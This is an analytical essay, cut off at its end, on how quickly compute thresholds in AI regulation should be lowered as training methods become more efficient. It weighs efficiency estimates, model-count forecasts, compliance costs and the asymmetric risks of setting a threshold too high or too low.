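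They also looked at the smallest model able to reach a low pass mark on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The computation it needed fell 50-fold among major developers and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included. Because the data cover 30 months, these falls amount to at least 4.8-fold and 36-fold a year. Efficiency varies more than 40-fold between models within some companies, so the most efficient model can pull far ahead of the average.

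A threshold meant to catch every model above a fixed capability has to track the compute that the most efficient developer needs to reach that capability. The catch-up figures suit this purpose better than the averages, but they are also the noisiest.

The studies also cover different stages of training. The 2024 estimate leaves out post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into a useful assistant. Post-training has since produced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, an August 2025 analysis found that reasoning models were as big an improvement on some benchmarks as the transformer, the design behind most modern language models.

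Reasoning models can use less computation in training and more in each answer. Scher compared two of Alibaba's Qwen models released seven and a half months apart. The newer one did better with about an eleventh of the training computation, but it wrote roughly seven times as much text on the tests. The critic objected that training computation no longer accounts for all the computation a capability requires. Scher thought running costs mattered less, because they are small compared with what many malicious users could afford. Under a threshold that counts only training, the newer model would count as about eleven times smaller.

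Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the output of a stronger one, seems to affect the estimate less than one might expect. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main 2025 estimate because the computation used in the final training run doesn't include what was spent on the stronger model. Scher thinks they should be included, since developers will keep learning from existing models. When Ho and colleagues included them, the central factor fell from 6 to 5. However, developers don't always disclose distillation, so some of the models in the main estimate may have been distilled.

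Newer models may also have an unfair advantage on old tests, because their training data can contain the questions and developers may tune them for well-known benchmarks. Either would make it look as if reaching an old capability now took less computation. Ho and colleagues checked for this by comparing benchmarks that leading companies report with ones they don't. Models scored 0.12 capability units higher on the reported benchmarks. By the paper's conversion, that equals a factor of about 2 in training computation, although random splits of the benchmarks produced a gap that large about a fifth of the time. Even without any gaming, the choice of test affects the estimate. When Mertens and colleagues switched from MMLU-Pro to a mathematics benchmark, shared progress over the same period rose from 7.5-fold to 11-fold, a difference that would compound to about a factor of 3 in five years.

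Many of the computation figures are outside estimates. Errors in them especially affect Scher's method, because it selects the model with the lowest figure at each level, so one underestimate can determine the whole trend. An early version of his analysis gave a yearly factor of about 200, largely because of wrong entries for two models. Short gaps between releases can also distort the yearly factor. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with a fifth of the training computation. Ho and colleagues point out that a careless analyst could turn this into a yearly factor of 5^12, or 244 million.

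### From one year to five

Suppose the schedule divides the threshold by 3 each year but the true factor is 16, Scher's median. The threshold would be 5.3 times too high after one year, 28 times too high after two and, if the same rate held, about 4,300 times too high after five.

The one-year figure is much easier to believe than the same rate sustained for five years. Sixteenfold progress a year for five years would bring a threshold of 10^26 FLOP down to about 10^20, which a single A100 chip could perform in half a week at its rated speed. At sixtyfold progress a year, the chip would need seven minutes. Barnett warns that a single consumer chip might one day be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, which would probably make rules based on computation unworkable, but a couple of years of data can't show that this will happen within five years.

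Many of Scher's trend lines are also very short. The one that gave 30,000 a year covers less than seven months of 2025, so a five-year schedule based on it would run almost nine times as long as the data. The line begins with Grok 3, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched about a week later with far less computation, by Scher's figures. The difference arose because Grok 3 was inefficient, not because new methods were invented that week. Later developers can remove that kind of inefficiency only once, and after that they need new methods to keep cutting computation at the same rate.

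The longer lines give smaller yearly factors, but still well above 3. Three of them run from GPT-4 in March 2023 to the summer of 2025 and give factors of 9, 11 and 16. Each rests on six to eight record-setting models, and GPT-4 was already more capable than the levels required, which probably makes the early fall look too steep. If these factors are right, a threshold cut threefold each year from March 2023 would have been 12 to 55 times too high by the summer of 2025.

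## What controlled experiments show about a single annual factor

The drift formula assumes that the true factor, g, is the same at every scale of training. Statistical studies can hardly test this, because the largest models in their data tend to be the newest. In a controlled experiment, researchers train otherwise identical models with and without an innovation and compare how much computation each needs.

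An innovation's compute-equivalent gain is the compute the old method needs to reach some level of performance, divided by the compute the new method needs to reach the same level. This gain can differ with scale. If the old method needs 10^22 FLOP and the new one needs 2.5 × 10^21, the gain is 4. At a higher level of performance, the old method might need 10^24 FLOP and the new one 10^23, a gain of 10.

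### Removing innovations one at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran such experiments for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They tested innovations from 2012 to 2023, the years covered by the study that found a halving time of about 8 months. They took a very small modern transformer, with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an alternative, usually an older one, and measured how much more computation the altered model needed to reach the same error.

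| Component | Comparison | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function, which transforms the signals inside the network | SwiGLU against GeLU | 1.17 |
| Positional encoding, which records word order | Rotary against sinusoidal | 1.44 |
| Normalisation, which keeps the network's internal values in a stable range | Before each block against after it | 1.87 |
| Learning-rate schedule, which sets the size of each adjustment during training | Three common schedules | Under 1.05 |
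| Optimiser, the rule for adjusting parameters | AdamW against SGD | 1.67 |

When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four of the changes at once, they measured a gain of only 1.33 for the modern version, compared with the 3.55 predicted by multiplying the separate results. They suspect that an old component performs worse among modern ones than it did in its original setting, which exaggerates the value of its replacement. The measurement is rough, since comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves gives a gain of 2.7.

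The experiments also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time. At about 10^15 FLOP, the transformer had a gain of 7.9. The paper multiplied this by published estimates for three improvements it hadn't tested: 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text, 3 for better datasets, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into pieces. The result is about 76. The 8-month halving time implies a gain of around 22,000 between 2014 and 2023, about 290 times as much.

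### Gains that grow with scale

To look for the missing factor, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers in a range of sizes, up to about 29 million parameters, and fitted this equation to each design:

loss − 1.9 = A / C^α

Here C is training computation, 1.9 is the error that no model can avoid on that text, and α determines how quickly the remaining error falls as computation increases. The fitted value of α was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for an early transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. The two transformers have nearly the same α, so the improvements between them are worth about the same at every scale tested. For the LSTM and the modern transformer, setting the two losses equal gives a gain proportional to

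C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) = C^0.28

where C is the computation used by the LSTM. Each tenfold increase in C nearly doubles the transformer's advantage.

Gundlach and colleagues found one other innovation whose value depends strongly on scale. Developers used to follow Kaplan scaling, a rule that put most of any extra computation into larger models. In 2022 the Chinchilla rule replaced it and put more into training data. They calculated the gain from this change with a published scaling law, without training any models.

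They then extended both results to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a 2023 training budget. At that scale, the move from LSTMs to early transformers contributes a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction 3.7 and everything else 2.6, which multiply to about 3,360. The first two, which depend on scale, account for 88 per cent of that total in logarithms. At 10^16 FLOP the total could be as low as 20. Over eleven years, the same inventions therefore average a factor of 2.1 a year at the larger scale and could average as little as about 1.3 at the smaller one.

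Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, makes a similar comparison for 2017 to 2025 with figures from the same research. The computation needed halved about every 7 months when training budgets grew over the period, but about every 13 months when they were held at 10^18 FLOP. Nearly all of the gain at the fixed budget came from the transformer.

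All these figures for large models depend on a long extrapolation. The LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, as Epoch AI points out, and the final runs took three days on eight chips. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two values of α by 25 per cent in either direction, keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860, equivalent to annual factors of 1.8 to 2.6. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP is nearly 8,000 times larger than the scale to which they extrapolated.

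The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but have published little on scaling LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap. The calculated gain from the Chinchilla correction is also uncertain. The paper's formula gives a gain of about 46 at 10^25 FLOP, whereas Ho and colleagues calculated a gain of 2 to 4 for the largest models of 2024.

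### The effect on a falling threshold

If gains are smaller at smaller scales, a factor measured near the frontier will be too high for the scales the threshold later falls to. A schedule based on that factor would lower the threshold too far, and the error would grow each year. The experiments did not test a falling threshold, so this is an inference from them. If an innovation's gain varied with scale as the transformer's did, its gain at the threshold after five annual cuts by a factor of 3 would be just over a fifth of what it was at the start.

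As a hypothetical example of how the error would build up, suppose that the correct annual factor, g, is 3 at 10^26 FLOP and drops by 0.5 for every tenfold fall in the correct threshold. The correct factors over five years would be 3, 2.8, 2.5, 2.3 and 2.2. If a schedule kept dividing by 3, its threshold would be correct after the first cut, but too low by a factor of 1.3 after the third, 2.3 after the fifth and 38 after the tenth.

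*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Forethought concludes that if much of the measured progress depends on growing training runs, such a cap would weaken more slowly than a threefold annual gain suggests.

Scher's catch-up estimates, which have a median of 16-fold a year, are evidence against the idea that methods improve more slowly at small scales. If they did, one might expect the computation needed for modest capabilities to fall more slowly than the computation needed for advanced ones, but the estimates show no such pattern. The computation needed fell between 9-fold and 70-fold a year at the four lowest capability levels, between 17-fold and 30,000-fold at the next five, and between 2-fold and 11-fold at the three highest.

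This is a weak test, because each of the three highest levels has only two record-setting models, released less than two months apart. Epoch AI notes that studies of this kind don't have enough good data to detect scale dependence reliably. The larger statistical studies mostly assume there is no scale dependence. For their main 2025 estimate, Ho and colleagues treated better methods as worth the same at every scale and left the alternative for future work.

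Distillation can also make small models improve quickly. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of an earlier model, BERT, with about 3 per cent of the training computation. These gains could grow as the threshold falls, because the best models to learn from would be further above it.

Some other innovations help more as scale increases, while others help less. Forethought cites a study in which mixture-of-experts models had a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP, and the gain kept growing with scale. It cites another in which filtering the training data helped at small scales but less and less as computation increased. The annual factor could therefore rise or fall over the schedule, depending on which kind of innovation dominates.

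Scher's measure is still closer to what a regulator needs, because it includes post-training and learning from larger models, while the experiments measured only errors in text prediction. It also implies much larger threshold errors. If the true factor is 16, a single cut by a factor of 3 leaves a bigger error than the hypothetical overshoot produces in five years. Scale dependence suggests that the factor will change over time, but it is a poor reason to start with slower cuts.

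### Jumps

Progress can also come in a single jump. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the transformer cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 7.2 (95 per cent interval 3.3 to 45.7). That is nearly two years of progress at the average rate they estimated.

At about 10^22 FLOP, Ho and colleagues' estimate is 6.6, while Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated 352 from their experiments. In Ho and colleagues' equation, error falls at the same rate with extra computation for every design, so the equation can't capture the growing advantage that the experiments suggest.

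The table shows how a jump of 7.2 would affect a smooth schedule. In this hypothetical case, ordinary progress halves the computation needed each year, the jump comes just after the second cut, and the schedule divides the threshold by 3 every year.

| Cut | Scheduled threshold (FLOP) | Correct threshold (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.3 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 1.5 times too low |
| Second | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 2.25 times too low |
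| Third | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 times too high |
| Fourth | 1.2 × 10^24 | 8.7 × 10^23 | 1.4 times too high |
| Fifth | 4.1 × 10^23 | 4.3 × 10^23 | 1.05 times too low |

The jump immediately takes the threshold from 2.25 times too low to 3.2 times too high. The average factor over the five years is almost exactly 3, so the threshold ends up almost right despite the errors in between. Without the jump, the threshold would be 7.6 times too low after the fifth cut, as in the main example. With a second jump of the same size, it would be nearly 7 times too high.

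A real jump would probably be less abrupt, since developers take time to adopt a new design and its advantage may grow only as they train larger models. But it would be hard to predict because, as Gundlach and colleagues warn, an innovation that matters a great deal at large scale can look modest in small tests. The Chinchilla correction may be an example. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests that the correction came as late as 2022 partly because the old rule did little harm until training runs became very large.

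### How Byrnes and Ho read the evidence

Byrnes, who says he has no experience of training language models, thinks the 8-month halving time is mostly an artefact of how researchers measured it. Suppose transformers are N times as efficient as LSTMs at 2018 scale and 10N times as efficient at 2025 scale. He argues that if the field switched to transformers in 2018 and then only made them larger, the statistical method would still show a further tenfold improvement by 2025. In this example, a threshold tied to a fixed capability would have needed one large cut in 2018 and none afterwards.

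One commenter doubted that the statistical method would make this mistake, because the data include models of different sizes from different years, so the study could in principle separate progress over time from the effect of scale. But the commenter conceded that size and date are so closely correlated that the results are very noisy. Byrnes replied that his concern was that people could easily misread the study's number, not that the study had made an error. Ho and colleagues had also tried equations in which the effect of scale changed over time, and these predicted the data almost as well as the one they chose.

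In his February 2026 revision, Byrnes estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, amount to less than a factor of 10, or about 1.3 a year. If nothing else reduced the compute needed for a given capability, a threshold divided by 3 each year would be about 65 times too low after five years. However, he counts better data and post-training separately, and both can also reduce the compute needed.

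Byrnes checked his view against nanochat, a recent small model that matches GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019. Training nanochat costs about $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2, a 600-fold fall in seven years. His rough guess is that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, software tuned to the hardware 2.5 and better data 8. Only the algorithms and the data clearly reduce the number of operations, by a combined factor of 40, or 1.7 a year.

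Shortly after Byrnes's post, Anson Ho, first author on the 2024 study, wrote in Epoch AI's newsletter that much of the measured progress could plausibly have come from scaling up a few scale-dependent innovations. He accepts that existing estimates, including his own, were misleading. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold progress a year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient, which seems hard to explain by the differences in their design.

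But Ho is wary of relying on a single paper that extrapolates across five orders of magnitude, takes its estimate of the effect of better data from other research and leaves out post-training. He also points out that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. One of the paper's co-authors commented on Byrnes's post that reinforcement learning and several newer design changes are important but fall outside the period the paper covers.

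Ho's best guess for total progress, including post-training, is about 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. At that rate, a schedule that divides by 3 each year would leave the threshold 412 times too high after five years. At the 1.7-fold rate from Byrnes's nanochat figures, the threshold would be about 17 times too low. The two rates differ partly because nanochat matches a 2019 model on fairly basic tests, while Ho's figure includes the post-training behind recent reasoning models.

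## What a threshold that is too low or too high costs

A threshold that is 412 times too high and one that is 17 times too low cause different harms. If the threshold is too low, developers of weaker models must meet duties that legislators intended for stronger ones, and the regulator has more models to check. If it is too high, the rule does not cover some of the models that worried the legislators. The size of the harm depends on how many models lie between the scheduled threshold and the correct one, and on what the rule requires.

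### How many more models a low threshold catches

Forecasts of model numbers assume a fixed threshold, but comparing forecasts for two thresholds gives some idea of how many more models are covered when the threshold is cut too far. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates how many models will exceed 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP by the end of each year through 2028.

They start with all the computation used for AI, which grows 4.1-fold a year in their central case. This figure is an average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with weights they chose by judgement. For 2025 and 2026, they assign 40 per cent of the total to training released models, and for the following two years, 30 per cent. The rest goes to research and running existing models. They then divide the training share among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023, and fill each size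 range with simulated models until its computation runs out. They run the simulation 1,000 times, varying the uncertain inputs.

The table shows their median forecasts, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
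| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Suppose the correct threshold at the end of 2028 is 10^26 FLOP, but the schedule has cut the actual threshold to 10^25 FLOP. This tenfold error is slightly larger than the 7.6-fold error in the main example. The regulator would oversee about 165 models instead of 81. The upper and lower ends of the intervals around these estimates also differ by a factor of a little over 2, so the doubling doesn't depend much on how fast the industry grows.

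A tenfold error causes only a doubling because of how Kumar and Manning divide up the computation. In their data, each tenfold size range receives about ten times as much computation as the range below it. Its models are also ten times as large, so each range below the largest model gains the same number of new models, about 15 a year.

An overshoot that grows by a factor of 1.5 a year takes 5.7 years to cover another tenfold range. On this forecast, the regulator would have to deal with two or three extra new models a year after the first cut and about 13 a year after the fifth. The extra work grows by a fixed amount each year, even though the error in the threshold multiplies.

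### Why the real number could be higher

That reassuring result may hold only for prominent models. Kumar and Manning used a database that includes a model only if it meets at least one criterion, such as wide use, high cost, many citations or record performance. Small models often meet none of them. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts at least 324 models that probably exceed 10^23 FLOP, of which only 156 are prominent enough for the database.

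Putting together counts from 2025 shows what lies further down.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Models above it | Date and source |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 2 | April 2025, Epoch AI's count in Kumar and Manning |
| 10^25 | About 30 | April 2025, Epoch AI's count in Kumar and Manning |
| 10^24 | 50 to 100 | Mid-2025, Scher and colleagues |
| 10^23 | At least 324 | May 2025, Epoch AI |

The first tenfold step down adds about 28 models, the second between 20 and 70, and the third more than 220. The counts use different definitions, and developers have been building models in the lower ranges for longer. Epoch AI found only two models above 10^23 FLOP in 2020, but developers released more than 40 in 2023. Even so, a falling threshold moves towards the compute levels where models are most numerous and records are least complete.

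Kumar and Manning suggest allowing for the missing models by giving smaller ones more of the computation. In one version, each size range receives only 3.2 times less computation than the range ten times larger. Each range then has about 3.2 times as many new models as the range above it, and the extra work multiplies as the error does.

In the main example, the scheduled threshold ends at 4.1 × 10^23 FLOP when 3.1 × 10^24 would be correct. Based on the 2025 counts, the correct threshold would have covered 30 to 100 models, and the scheduled one at least 50 and perhaps several hundred. Both counts would be much higher after five more years of growth.

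The forecasts are uncertain. Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell within its 90 per cent interval, but the data they fitted it to included those years. Later counts are slightly better evidence. Epoch AI counted 24 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024 and about 30 by mid-April 2025. At that pace, there would have been roughly 45 by the end of 2025, the same as the median forecast.

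Epoch AI expects faster growth at the higher threshold than Kumar and Manning do. Its median forecast is about 80 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2028, compared with their 47 at the end of 2027. It expects 235 by 2030, or 61 if investment stalls and 528 if it booms.

None of these totals is the number of models that a particular law would cover. Kumar and Manning point out that the EU Act doesn't apply to models available only elsewhere, and that it may not cover image and video generators. But companies that modify someone else's model might also have duties, and neither forecast counts them.

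### What compliance costs

Heim and Koessler expect a fixed threshold to cover more startups and academics as methods improve, which would burden those developers and make oversight more expensive. They see a possible dilemma, because the same progress would be a reason both to lower the threshold and to raise it. An annual cut responds only to the reason to lower it and brings in still more small developers.

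Neither they nor Kumar and Manning estimate the cost of compliance, but an example shows how it could burden a small developer. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 rental prices, a training run at the correct threshold of 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP costs about $2.2 million, and one at the scheduled threshold of 4.1 × 10^23 FLOP costs about $290,000. If the required evaluations and paperwork cost $100,000 per model, a figure chosen only for this example, they would add about 5 per cent to the cost of the first run and 35 per cent to the cost of the second. A large company would barely notice these requirements, but they could stop a university lab from training a model.

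The EU Act lets a provider contest its classification, and Heim and Koessler likewise want companies to be able to relax security measures once they have shown a model is safe enough. But getting the evidence to show this may account for much of the cost.

A low threshold can also make the public less safe. If a regulator has enough staff to examine 81 models properly but must examine 165, each model gets about half the attention it needs, including the few that could do serious damage. Kumar and Manning warn that governments may fail to build enough capacity if they underestimate how many models their thresholds will cover.

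*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 article in the AI publication Transformer, defends thresholds mainly by arguing that testing every new model for dangerous capabilities would ruin many small companies and waste effort on thousands of harmless models. Like Heim and Koessler, it supports using the threshold only as a first filter. If the threshold falls too fast, more and more small developers have to run the tests.

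### How the errors would affect a ban

An error in the threshold does more harm when crossing it is forbidden. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre, and smaller runs would need no permission.

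The agreement would also require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* calculates that a cluster of that size would take 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, so anyone using unmonitored chips to break the ban would have to run them for two years. The calculation assumes low-precision arithmetic and chips working at half their rated speed, which Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic.

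The table cuts these thresholds by a fixed factor each year only as an illustration, and it uses the same chips throughout. MIRI does not propose this schedule. Under the draft, the head of the agreement's technical body could change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless a council led by the United States and China approved it.

| | Threshold for the ban (FLOP) | Time on 16 H100s | Threshold for approval (FLOP) | Time on 16 H100s |
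|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10^24 | 730 days | 10^22 | 7.3 days |
| After five twofold cuts | 3.1 × 10^22 | 23 days | 3.1 × 10^20 | 5.5 hours |
| After five threefold cuts | 4.1 × 10^21 | 3 days | 4.1 × 10^19 | 43 minutes |

If the true factor is 2 and the schedule divides by 3, the agreement would wrongly ban runs that take 3 to 23 days on such a cluster. MIRI estimates that a 10^24 run costs about $1 million, so at the same prices these runs would cost about $4,000 to $31,000. After five years the ban would cover some runs that initially needed no permission. A single H100 could cross the approval threshold in less than 12 hours, although MIRI chose that threshold partly so that hobbyists wouldn't cross it by accident.

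If the true factor is 3 but the schedule only halves the threshold each year, the same runs of 3 to 23 days would remain legal with approval, even though they could produce models more capable than the ban was meant to allow.

Even a threshold cut at exactly the right rate would become hard to enforce. If training methods become three times as efficient each year for five years, a run that once took 16 H100s two years would take them three days. A lower threshold makes that run illegal but doesn't help inspectors find it. To make the run take two years again, the agreement would have to reduce the largest cluster allowed to go unmonitored from 16 chips to about a fifteenth of a chip.

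Scher and colleagues would deal with this by slowing the progress itself. Their agreement would limit approved training runs to techniques on an official list and restrict research into better ones. They want to bring the true factor close to 1. If they succeeded, annual cuts would only make the threshold too low.

### What passes beneath a high threshold

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is fixed, which makes it an example of an undershoot with an assumed factor of 1. According to MIRI, training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3, the model on which R1 is based, at 3 × 10^24. All three models were close to the state of the art in 2025 but below the EU threshold.

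Legislators chose that threshold in 2023. Heim and Koessler say such a figure makes sense if the regulator has decided that systems like GPT-4, then the leading model, need oversight. A model close to the state of the art two years later was very probably at least as capable as GPT-4. If the EU had halved the threshold in 2024 and again in 2025, it would have fallen to 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, low enough to cover all three models. Dividing it by 1.5 each time would have brought it to 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which would have covered gpt-oss-120B but not the DeepSeek models.

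Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, used 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, nine times the figure for R1. But Epoch AI inferred this from benchmark scores, because Anthropic had not published how much compute it used, so citing the estimate as proof that DeepSeek's methods were nine times as efficient would be circular. This kind of uncertainty makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a threshold has drifted too high.

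A missed model isn't necessarily dangerous. MIRI did not consider even the most advanced models of the time dangerous in the sense that concerned it, so these three show how models can fall below a threshold, not that any catastrophe followed. The Commission could also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but it would first have to notice the model without the help of the automatic duty to notify.

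Some methods could produce a capable model with less computation than almost any threshold. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 newsletter article, describes how the Japanese company Sakana AI merged existing models into one that did better on benchmarks than the originals. This took very little computation because no model had to be trained from scratch. The article does not settle how well the method would work elsewhere. If it works well, lowering the threshold would not solve the problem, and a rule would also have to count the computation used to train the original models.

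### Errors that cannot be undone

A regulator can raise a threshold that has fallen too low, although some of the damage will last. A startup that closed may not reopen, and a useful medical model may arrive years late. Barnett argues that the worst consequences of a threshold that is too high would be almost impossible to reverse.

His August 2026 paper lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and rates how hard each would be to undo. He rates four as reversible, such as states refusing inspections, six as difficult, and five as almost impossible. Those five include developing a catastrophically dangerous model and releasing one. He counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe directly, if it could speed up AI research enough to produce a dangerous successor, or if someone could modify it to do so.

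Even if the model were deleted, no one could be sure that every copy was gone. During training, developers normally keep copies on many chips and save intermediate versions. The parameters of the largest openly available models take up only about a terabyte, so they are easy to copy. A developer might also keep a copy deliberately, which would be much easier than stealing one from outside.

Running a model also takes far less hardware than training it. Barnett cites figures of 10,000 to 100,000 chips for training a frontier model and only a few for running a copy. A government needs to watch a limited number of large data centres before a model is trained, but afterwards it may have to watch every small cluster that could run it. Even that may not be enough once the developer has released the model publicly.

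The ratings are Barnett's judgements, and they matter for an undershoot only if the models the threshold misses are dangerous. A threshold that is 7.6 times too high does no irreversible harm if every model in the gap is harmless. Barnett says nobody knows where the point of no return lies. He treats this as a reason to act early, but it also means nobody can say how many times too high a threshold must be before the risk becomes serious.

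### The dispute over which error is worse

MIRI accepts that a low threshold would sacrifice much value, but considers a high one "very dangerous". It compares setting a threshold to driving in fog towards a cliff an unknown distance away, when it is sensible to brake. It also expected the agreement to take one or two years to come into force. If methods improved threefold a year over that period, a run of 10^24 FLOP would then match a run of 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP using the methods available when MIRI wrote, about the scale of R1 and gpt-oss-120B. MIRI's low starting figure therefore already allows for some of the progress that an annual cut is meant to offset.

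This case is strongest if a model above the threshold might kill or disempower humanity, as MIRI fears. A reader who thinks that very unlikely has much less reason to accept a large overshoot. Barnett's work and the draft agreement also come from MIRI staff, so the three works are not independent support for the same conclusion.

In 2024, Heim and Koessler described a threshold of 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP, below the most advanced models of the time, as very cautious. It would give a wide margin of safety but would be the most likely to burden companies whose models later proved harmless. A threshold above all existing models would burden very few companies but could miss risky models. They think a low threshold could still be right if society adapts too slowly to more capable models. But their upper-limit argument implies that if defences improve quickly, even a threshold that tracks efficiency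 perfectly could end up too low.

The *Hyperdimensional* article questions whether thresholds are much use at any level. American banking law treats banks differently according to their size, and companies generally want to grow. Computation, by contrast, is an expense that developers already want to reduce, and a threshold gives them another reason. The article reports that within about a year, the company Cohere matched and surpassed the original GPT-4 with about an eighteenth as many parameters. The computation may have fallen by a different factor, since it also depends on how much training data Cohere used.

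If that argument is right, a threshold can affect its own drift. Developers just above it have an extra reason to look for ways to use less compute, and their discoveries may spread to others, which would raise the true factor. The size of this effect is hard to estimate, but it may be small because training costs already give companies a strong reason to economise.

According to the article, regulators could raise the threshold as the largest models grow, which would leave smaller companies free to reach the same capabilities soon afterwards, or leave it unchanged and eventually regulate much of the industry. By the article's reasoning, a third option, cutting the threshold every year, would be the most burdensome because it would cover small developers soonest. The article also relied on a lack of obvious harm from advanced AI, but that argument is weaker now that the Commission has questioned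 OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

Critics and supporters of thresholds also disagree about how closely computation tracks risk. Epoch AI's list puts Metabrain, a model from the oil company Aramco, at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the EU threshold, while R1 is well below it. R1 is probably the more capable of the two, and if so, no single compute threshold can cover it and leave Metabrain out. A weaker link between computation and danger reduces the safety gained by lowering the threshold but barely changes the cost of covering more developers.

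### Reporting duties and bans

The *Transformer* article is about spotting dangerous capabilities when they first appear, so it sets aside whether thresholds should rise or fall in the long run. The answer depends heavily on what happens after a model crosses the threshold.

When a threshold triggers a duty to report, setting it too high leaves the regulator uninformed about some models. Developers would probably have trained those models anyway, so the harm is the lost chance that a report would have led to better security, further tests or a delayed release. A threshold that is too low mainly takes time and money, and the regulator can raise it if the reports contain nothing alarming. A threshold that is somewhat too low is therefore fairly easy to accept, as long as the regulator has enough staff to read the reports.

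Both errors do more harm under a ban. If the threshold is too high, the law permits the training run it was meant to prevent, and Barnett's argument about irreversibility applies in full. He notes that the measures he analyses are less relevant to governments that rely mainly on legal liability or company reports. If the threshold is too low, developers lose the model and everyone else loses any benefits it would have brought. Scher and colleagues try to limit this loss by letting people keep using existing models and allowing exceptions for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

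For a ban, the choice between cutting the threshold too fast and too slowly depends mainly on how likely a model just above the correct threshold is to cause a catastrophe. Someone who thinks this fairly likely should prefer to cut too fast, while someone who thinks it very unlikely could reasonably prefer to cut too slowly, particularly if the ban would stop thousands of small training runs.

The EU's rules are stricter than a reporting duty but less strict than a ban. They require developers to reduce risks and protect their models, but they don't forbid training above 10^25 FLOP. Officials can also reclassify individual models in either direction, which lets them correct some errors one at a time. Drift therefore does less harm than it would if compute alone determined a model's classification, but the corrections take work, and a threshold that is off by a factor of 7.6 could require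 dozens of them.

Heim and Koessler would generally use computation only as a first filter, but they would let it determine the required safeguards when a threshold is high enough to affect only a few well-resourced companies. One example is a rule that large providers of computing power must check who their customers are. An annual cut can undermine this exception, because a duty that is reasonable for a few large companies may be much harder to justify once the threshold has fallen far enough to include a university lab.

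## Choosing a rate when the two errors cost different amounts

When one error would do more harm than the other, a regulator should usually choose a factor that makes the worse error less likely, even if it differs from their best estimate of the true factor. People leave early for the airport for the same reason, since missing a flight is worse than waiting for one. A regulator more worried about the threshold being too high than too low should therefore cut it a little faster than the evidence suggests.

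Decision theorists call the harm an error does its loss. The loss is asymmetric when errors of equal size in opposite directions do different amounts of harm. To find the best annual factor, the regulator needs a loss function, which assigns a loss to each possible error, and a probability distribution for the true factor.

### The quantile rule

The simplest assumption is that the cost is proportional to the logarithm of the error, so a threshold at four times the right level costs twice as much as one at double the right level. Let H be the cost per unit of logarithmic error when the threshold is too high, and L the cost per unit when it is too low.

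Now suppose the regulator lowers the threshold slightly. If it was too high, the cost falls at the rate H, and if it was too low, the cost rises at the rate L. Lowering it therefore pays for as long as H times the probability of being too high exceeds L times the probability of being too low. The two balance when

probability that the threshold is too high = L / (L + H)

The best threshold is the L / (L + H) quantile of the probability distribution for the correct threshold, which is the median when the two costs are equal. In *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, Christoffersen and Diebold (1997) derive the same rule for forecasts in general and note that it holds for a distribution of any shape.

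If being too high is four times as bad as being too low, the fraction is 1/5, and the regulator should choose the 20th percentile of the correct threshold. Faster progress means a lower correct threshold, so this corresponds to the 80th percentile of the true factor. If the true factor is constant but unknown, the same annual factor is best in every year, however long the schedule runs.

### An example with an eight-month halving time

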